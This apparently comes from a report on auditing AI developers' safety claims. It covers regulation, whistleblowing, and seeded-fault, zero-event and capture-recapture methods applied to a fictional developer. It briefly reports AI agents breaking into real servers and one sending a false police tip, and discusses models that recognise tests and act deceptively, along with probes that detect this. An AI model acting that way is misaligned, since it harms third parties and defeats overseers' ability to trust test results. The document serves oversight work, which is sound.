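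Whether these powers cover the tests that went wrong is disputed. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. The Next Web reported that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers such testing. The exemption applies to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not to testing in real-world conditions.

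The companies could argue that they intended a sealed laboratory test, and that an accidental internet connection doesn't make it a real-world test. The Commission could reply that the agents attacked real servers. OpenAI never meant to release the research prototype that helped break into Hugging Face, so the exemption seems easier to claim for that model than for Claude Haiku 4.5, which was already on sale when it sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

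According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. If the exemption covers the tests, Europe's strongest powers will mostly begin when a model goes on the market, which the incidents of 2026 suggest can be too late. If the exemption does not cover them, developers will have a reason to make their test environments safer, but perhaps also to run fewer of the tests that reveal dangerous abilities.

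### Staff as a source of evidence

Employees can see things that no regulator would know to ask for. In TD Bank's branches, tellers recognised money laundering that the software had missed. SB 53 helps some AI employees play a similar role by protecting them from retaliation if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 itself. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports.

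SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor, or an engineer on another team who notices that someone has switched off an alarm, might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities, but a company can take serious risks without breaking any law. SB 53 also limits who may receive the report, mainly to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act, which leaves out outside evaluators such as METR.

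That omission may matter in a dispute at OpenAI. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was the job. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

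Both sides could be partly right. A company that shares secrets with an evaluator needs rules about who may send what, and a researcher can break those rules for good reasons. To judge the dismissals, an outsider would need to know what the three sent to METR, which rule it broke, and whether OpenAI had punished other employees for similar breaches. OpenAI has a reason not to publish sensitive material, but it could show the file to an independent lawyer.

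In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If so, future audits could suffer too. Interviews help evaluators because staff can explain which figures are misleading and which records are missing. Employees who aren't sure what they can safely say will probably answer only the questions asked.

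## How could a claimed safety gate be tested, and what would the result prove?

Calder, a fictional AI developer, announces that every model gets a risk review before internal deployment. Its figures are also invented, but real developers make similar claims. Calder gives an outside examiner six months in its offices, with access to staff, files and system logs. The examiner wants to know whether the claim is true and whether the reviews would stop a dangerous model.

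### Restating the claim so that it can fail

As it stands, hardly any discovery could refute the claim. If the examiner found an unreviewed model, Calder could reply that it was only a new version of an old one, that a small trial was not a deployment, or that two engineers had reviewed it over lunch. The examiner and Calder therefore need to agree on definitions before anyone opens the records:

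- **Model:** any new set of weights, and any existing model that gains a new tool, such as a web browser.
- **Internal deployment:** the first time anybody outside the team that trained the model can run it, including for tests.
- **Risk review:** a written assessment by someone with the authority to refuse.
- **Before:** the reviewer approves the model before that first run.

OpenAI was still testing the research prototype that helped break into Hugging Face. If "deployment" doesn't include testing, a developer could run such a model without any review and still keep its promise.

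Strictly, one exception makes "every" false. Few processes that depend on people would meet that standard, so the examiner should also ask Calder to say in advance what rate it would accept as good, such as 95%. Otherwise Calder may decide afterwards that whatever rate the test finds is satisfactory.

### Counting deployments from the logs

The review team's files contain 54 reviews from the six months. The team can't list models it never heard about, so the examiner needs a separate record of deployments. Calder's computers log which weights they load, when, and for whom. The examiner counts 60 deployments in those logs. Six had no review, and nine had a review dated after the model's first use.

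| What Calder could report | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews on the team's list that it completed | 54 of 54 | 100% |
| Deployments that had a review at some point | 54 of 60 | 90% |
| Deployments that had a review before use | 45 of 60 | 75% |

All three figures are true, but only the last can be used to test the claim. An independent list made a similar difference in Iraq. Khan and Gopal found that about one airstrike in five killed civilians, whereas the coalition had acknowledged civilian deaths in one in 157.

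The logs need checking too. A team might run a model on rented computers outside the main system, but the invoices for computing time should reveal it. A document's version history is better evidence of dates than a date typed on a form. The examiner should also compare the model the reviewers assessed with the one staff used, because a review finished three weeks early may describe a model that has since been trained further.

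If the logs are complete, the 75% is exact for these six months. As an estimate of how Calder usually works, it has a 95% interval of about 63% to 84%, and even the upper end is well short of "every". The examiner may learn more from the 15 exceptions than from the average. If they were mostly small updates to old models, they point to an untidy process, but the failure is more serious if they were Calder's most capable models, which teams were impatient to use and which most needed the gate.

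### Watching reviews and counting what they change

The examiner then sits in on ten randomly chosen reviews, with little notice. In eight, the reviewers read the test results and question the team about them. In the other two, they approve the model after reading only the team's summary. This result is compatible with a true rate of proper reviews anywhere from 44% to 97%, and reviewers probably take more care with a stranger in the room. But the examiner has learned one way a review can go wrong.

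Next, the examiner asks what the reviews changed. Suppose none of the 54 reviews delayed or altered a deployment. A critic would call the process a rubber stamp, and Calder would reply that its models were safe.

Both could be right on this evidence. Assuming reviewers caught every fault serious enough to stop a model, the chance of 54 reviews without a stop would be about 0.3% if one model in ten had such a fault, and 58% if one in a hundred did. The lack of stops is therefore suspicious only if serious faults are fairly common, and nobody yet knows whether they are.

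A strict gate can also work without ever blocking anything, because teams that expect hard questions may fix problems beforehand or abandon a risky model. Such deterrence should leave traces, such as cancelled requests, heavily revised drafts, and messages about what the reviewers would accept. Engineers should also be able to name something they changed because a review was coming. If nobody can, deterrence is a less convincing explanation for the lack of rejections.

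Frequent stops would also be ambiguous. They could come from strict reviewers or from careless teams who submit anything and leave the reviewers to find the problems.

### Planting known faults

A seeded test removes much of this ambiguity. The examiner puts a known fault into a review and checks whether the reviewers catch it.

US airports have used such tests for years. Undercover testers try to carry weapons and fake explosives past Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screeners. In one round, screeners missed them in 67 of 70 trials, according to Fortune (2015). One tester set off a metal detector, but the officer who did the pat-down missed the fake explosive taped to the tester's back. If the trials fairly represented the checkpoints, the true detection rate was probably no higher than 12%. The TSA could not have learned this by counting the passengers it had screened.

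In *TSA* (2015), John Roth, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, told Congress about covert tests at eight airports. The auditors who ran the tests had no special training, so the results are hard to attribute to unusual skill. The results were similar at every airport, and the auditors found "layers of security simply missing".

At Calder, the examiner plants 20 faulty files among the real ones. The faults imitate the incidents of 2026, with five files of each kind. The examiner counts a fault as caught only if the reviewer delays the deployment, because a comment that nobody acts on does not prevent harm.

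| Planted fault | Caught |
|---|---|
| Safety results from an earlier version of the model | 5 of 5 |
| Monitoring switched off for some runs | 5 of 5 |
| An agent free to submit forms on live websites | 3 of 5 |
| A "sealed" test environment with an internet connection | 1 of 5 |
| All faults | 14 of 20 |

The reviewers caught 70% of the faults, with a 95% interval of 46% to 88%. They held up none of the 54 real models, so they were not simply refusing everything. Five files of each kind are too few to establish separate rates, but the results can help the examiner decide what to investigate. For example, the form may have a box marked "isolated" that the reviewers trust instead of asking somebody to test the connection. In that case, a second reviewer reading the same form would probably miss the fault too.

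If faults are equally common in all 60 deployments and reviewers catch real faults as often as planted ones, the gate stops about 53% of faulty models (75% × 70%) before anyone uses them, even though Calder could have described the same process as 100% complete.

### How seeded tests go wrong

A seeded test works only if the people under test don't recognise it. The Government Accountability Office's *Aviation Security* (2019) compared covert tests run by local airport staff with the same tests run by headquarters staff, using about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the following six months. In every six-month period, headquarters staff found lower detection rates at passenger checkpoints than local staff did. At one airport, the official in charge of local testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests. At another, a screener said that colleagues often recognised a test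 because the testers always used the same bag.

Local teams also built many of their own test items, so some were easier to find than others. A separate TSA office used better methods. It chose airports at random, warned the local director only just before starting, tested several checkpoints at once, and left after the first round because word of the tests would spread.

Calder's safety team would face the same difficulty if it tested its own colleagues, who might notice a model that nobody had heard of. Someone outside the review team should therefore write the files, and at least one senior person must know about them so that no team acts on a false approval. Reviewers who discover one planted file will check the next one more carefully, so the examiner should compare early results with later ones.

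A detection rate also can't show how common the real faults are. GAO has tested the US federal health insurance marketplace by applying for subsidised cover for fictitious people. The marketplace approved all four fictitious applicants for 2024, according to GAO's *Patient Protection And Affordable Care Act* (2025), and 18 of 20 for 2025 still had cover that September, according to Axios' *Obamacare exchanges vulnerable to fraud* (2025). The marketplace's checks let through most fictitious applicants of this kind. But GAO rightly cautions against generalising the results to the marketplace's actual enrollees, because the tests didn't measure how many enrollees are fictitious.

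Finding a weakness doesn't fix it, either. TSA inspectors submitted nine vulnerabilities from covert tests to an agency-wide repair process that began in 2015. By September 2018 the process had formally resolved none of them, and officials had sometimes taken up to seven months to decide which office should start. In a new round of tests in 2017, screeners, their equipment or their procedures failed more than half the time. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) quotes a source who said a failure rate of 80% was "in the ballpark". That rate suggests an improvement on the earlier 67 failures in 70 tests only if the two rounds were equally difficult.

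A more recent audit hardly reached the people who could act on it. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, the department restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them TSA leaders. Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, testified that the department had implemented all the recommendations, but in March 2026 the inspector general wrote that his office had received no evidence of this. Calder's examiner should therefore agree in advance who will see the results, and plant the same kinds of fault again a few months later.

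### What does a record of zero prove?

The seeded test also helps explain why 54 real reviews stopped nothing. The calculation starts from a rule statisticians use when an event has not happened yet.

If each of n independent cases has the same chance p of going wrong, the chance that all of them go right is (1 − p)^n. The largest p still reasonably compatible with a clean record, called the 95% upper bound, is the value that makes this chance 5%. For more than about 30 cases, the bound is close to 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. After 60 cases without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/60, or 5%.

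In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting no serious complications from new keyhole operations. None of the published series they examined included a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. They calculated that the true risk could still have been as high as four in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

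The rule assumes that someone would notice every failure. If people detect only a share d of failures, the chance of a recorded failure in each case is pd, and the upper bound on p grows to about 3/(nd). Calder's reviewers caught 70% of planted faults and found no faults in 54 real models, so the bound is 3/(54 × 0.7), or about 8%. If their true detection rate is only 46%, the bound is 12%. Faults of these kinds are probably not very common among the models that Calder reviews. Before the seeded test, the absence of stops could not support that conclusion. The conclusion doesn't cover the six models that skipped review.

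An upper bound on the failure rate is easy to mistake for an estimate. A company with ten clean deployments has a bound of about 26%, and one with 300 has a bound of 1%, but the first company may just be newer. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cautions that people who use the bound to be conservative may make worse decisions later. A regulator that treated every new developer as having a 26% failure rate might send all its inspectors to small companies with weak models. The paper recommends combining the clean record with other knowledge about the risk and keeping the whole range of uncertainty.

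Calder also reports that none of its 60 deployments led to a serious incident. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 5% on the rate of serious incidents too, if Calder notices every one. The seeded test measured what reviewers catch in a file, so the examiner needs another way to find out how many incidents Calder misses.

### How many incidents did nobody record?

Calder's internal log contains 40 cases, most of them minor, in which a model did something without permission. Outside researchers, working from public traces as Transluce did, find 25 cases involving Calder's models. Ten cases are on both lists, so the lists contain 55 different cases.

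Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate animal populations they can't count directly. They catch some fish, tag them, put them back, and later check what share of a second catch has tags. Here, Calder's log corresponds to the first catch, and the 25 cases that outsiders found correspond to the second. The log contains ten of those 25 cases, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all incidents, its 40 cases imply a total of 100.

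| | Found by outsiders | Not found by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| In Calder's log | 10 | 30 |
| Not in Calder's log | 15 | 45 (estimate) |

The estimate of 45 is the product of the two groups that appear on only one list, divided by the overlap: 30 × 15 / 10. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* uses this formula to estimate unrecorded deaths. Because only ten cases appear on both lists, the estimated total of 100 has a wide 95% interval, roughly 70 to 150. If the examiner had missed two of the ten matches, the overlap would be eight and the estimated total would rise to 125.

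Those figures also depend on strong assumptions. Both lists must cover the same period and use the same definition of an incident. Being on one list must not affect an incident's chance of being on the other. And at least one of the lists must be equally likely to pick up every incident.

When a case on one list is more likely to be on the other, the lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* gives an example from Norway. If the police and the labour inspectorate know about a death at work, the doctor has probably heard too and will record it as work-related. AI researchers may likewise use a company's own disclosures to decide where to search for incidents. The estimate could instead be too high if Calder logs mainly what happens on its own servers while outsiders see only public websites. The lists would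 then overlap little even if each were nearly complete for its own kind of incident.

The lists can also overlap too much even if the people who make them have no contact. Suppose there were 60 conspicuous incidents, of which Calder logged half and outsiders found a third, and 200 subtle ones, of which Calder logged 5% and outsiders found 2.5%. On average, Calder would have 40 cases, outsiders would have 25, and about ten would be on both lists. Those are the numbers in the example, but the true total would be 260.

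It is impossible to tell from the two lists alone which of these situations Calder is in. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three sources, because a third is needed to assess whether the first two depend on each other. For AI incidents, the third could be a list from the owners of the websites. The Philippine researchers found that two official lists of deaths depended heavily on each other, so they merged the two before comparing the combined list with church records. For the same reason, news reports that only repeat a company's disclosures should go into the company's list.

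Even three lists leave a lot of uncertainty. In *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology*, Braeye, Verheagen and colleagues (2016) simulated outbreaks of 5,000 cases and tried to estimate that number from three imperfect surveillance systems. No method was accurate in every scenario. In the most complicated one, the methods that allowed for dependence between the systems came within 20% to 30% of the true number. That much error would be tolerable for Calder, since the examiner mostly needs to know whether the company misses a few incidents or most of them.

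The method has also produced useful results with real records. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries* (Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues, 2021) compared an official Swedish register of 70,063 work injuries with an insurer's list of 44,075. It found 31,189 injuries on both lists and estimated that another 13,522 were on neither, although the simple formula gives about 16,000.

The missing injuries were mostly mild. Both lists missed about 18% of injuries where the worker had no hospital or specialist care, but only 3.4% of those that put someone in hospital. Kreshpaj and colleagues also found more under-reporting among people in insecure jobs, which is a reason to ask whether Calder's contractors feel able to report what they see.

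If Calder detects only 40% of serious incidents, the upper bound on their rate rises from 5% to 12.5% of deployments. The Swedish pattern suggests that Calder would detect more than 40% of them, so the true bound may be closer to 5%. But injured workers usually know they are hurt, while a serious break-in by a model can leave no obvious sign. OpenAI took 54 days to find the one at the Medicare portal. Calder could measure its detection rate more directly by adding harmless simulated break-ins to its logs and counting how many trigger alerts.

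### Was a bad result a bad decision?

Suppose Calder's reviewers estimate a 2% chance of an incident and approve a model, and an incident follows. Many people would judge the approval careless, although it may have been a reasonable risk.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested how strongly results affect such judgements. They gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions to rate from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and probably add five years to his life, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. Across seven pairs of cases, success raised the average rating by 0.70 points. In nearly half of the comparisons, a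 student gave both versions the same rating, perhaps because many remembered their earlier answers.

Twenty students are a small sample, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports a replication with 692 people that also found the effect.

Baron and Hershey accept a result as legitimate evidence about a decision when the evaluator doesn't know what the decision maker knew, especially if the decision maker has a motive to mislead. Outsiders who judge an AI company are usually in that position, so a serious incident is a good reason to demand the review file. Once they have it, they should judge whether the approval was reasonable given what the reviewers knew or could easily have found out.

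Similarly, even if Calder's six unreviewed models caused no harm, that wouldn't show that skipping the reviews was sensible.

A series of results is much more informative than one. Suppose reviewers estimate a 2% risk of an incident for each of 50 deployments. If the estimates are right and incidents are unrelated, there is a 64% chance of at least one incident, so a single incident is weak evidence against the reviewers. The chance of five or more is about one in 300, so after five incidents the examiner would reasonably conclude that the reviewers had underestimated the risk.

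### Disasters too rare to count

Such a series will never exist for the worst outcomes. Calder would need about 30,000 deployments without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 causes one. At 120 deployments a year, that would take 250 years. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would still take 25 years, and a risk of one in 1,000 per deployment would be alarming.

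Near misses can provide some of the missing evidence because they happen more often than accidents. On 29 January 2025, a passenger jet and an Army helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. Between October 2021 and December 2024, the airport had handled 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings without such a collision. The rule of three would have put the risk below about one in 300,000 per take-off or landing. But investigators also counted 15,214 occasions in that period when a helicopter and a commercial plane came close, Michigan Public (2025) reported. Of these, 85, or more than two a month, were serious near misses in which the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

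These records were available before the crash. The chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) told reporters that they came from a voluntary reporting system that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have used at any time, according to FlightGlobal. The board later concluded that the FAA had neither analysed the data sufficiently nor acted in time, and had not acted on recommendations from local air traffic controllers, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*.

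Calder could also define near misses in advance. One kind would be a model that tried to leave its test environment and was stopped only by the last barrier. Another would be a late review that found a fault after staff had used the model. Each case shows which layers failed and which one held. Calder should publish both the number of near misses and the number of runs in which one could have happened, so that outsiders can calculate a rate.

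Near misses are only a partial substitute, because nobody knows in advance how many of them correspond to one disaster. In 2024 the FAA could not have predicted from the 85 close encounters whether a collision was a month or 20 years away, although they were a good reason to move the helicopters. The count can also rise because staff report more honestly. If Calder's managers punish teams for high counts, the teams will soon report fewer near misses. An AI catastrophe might also be unlike any earlier near miss.

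### Models that change or recognise a test

A pilot flying into Washington this year faces much the same risks as last year, but a developer's models may be very different from last year's. Calder's 60 clean deployments support a bound of 5% only if the next model is like the previous 60. If only the latest five resemble the next model, the bound is 45%. Calder could collect data faster by deploying more models, but it would be taking more risks to measure them.

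The results of testing Calder's staff should stay valid for longer. Whether reviewers notice a wrong internet setting depends more on their habits and the review form than on the model, so a seeded test from March is probably still useful in September. It will become less useful if Calder gives the reviews to an AI model, which could recognise a planted file, or if new models have kinds of faults that the examiner did not think to plant.

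If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, even a long run of passes is weak evidence of its aims, and outside records cannot fully solve this problem.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, propose also letting outside evaluators examine a model's internal activity. One tool is a linear probe, a simple program that learns to recognise patterns in that activity. In a study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The researchers needed access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators usually lack. Seth and Sankarapu don't think such methods are mature enough to settle the question on their own.

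The 1% of honest responses that the probe flags matters when deception is rare. Suppose Calder's model gives a million responses, of which 100 are deceptive. The probe would flag 95 to 99 of those, along with about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. A single flag would be far too weak as evidence to show that the model had been deceptive, but Calder's staff could find nearly all the deceptive responses by reading about 10,000 instead of a million.
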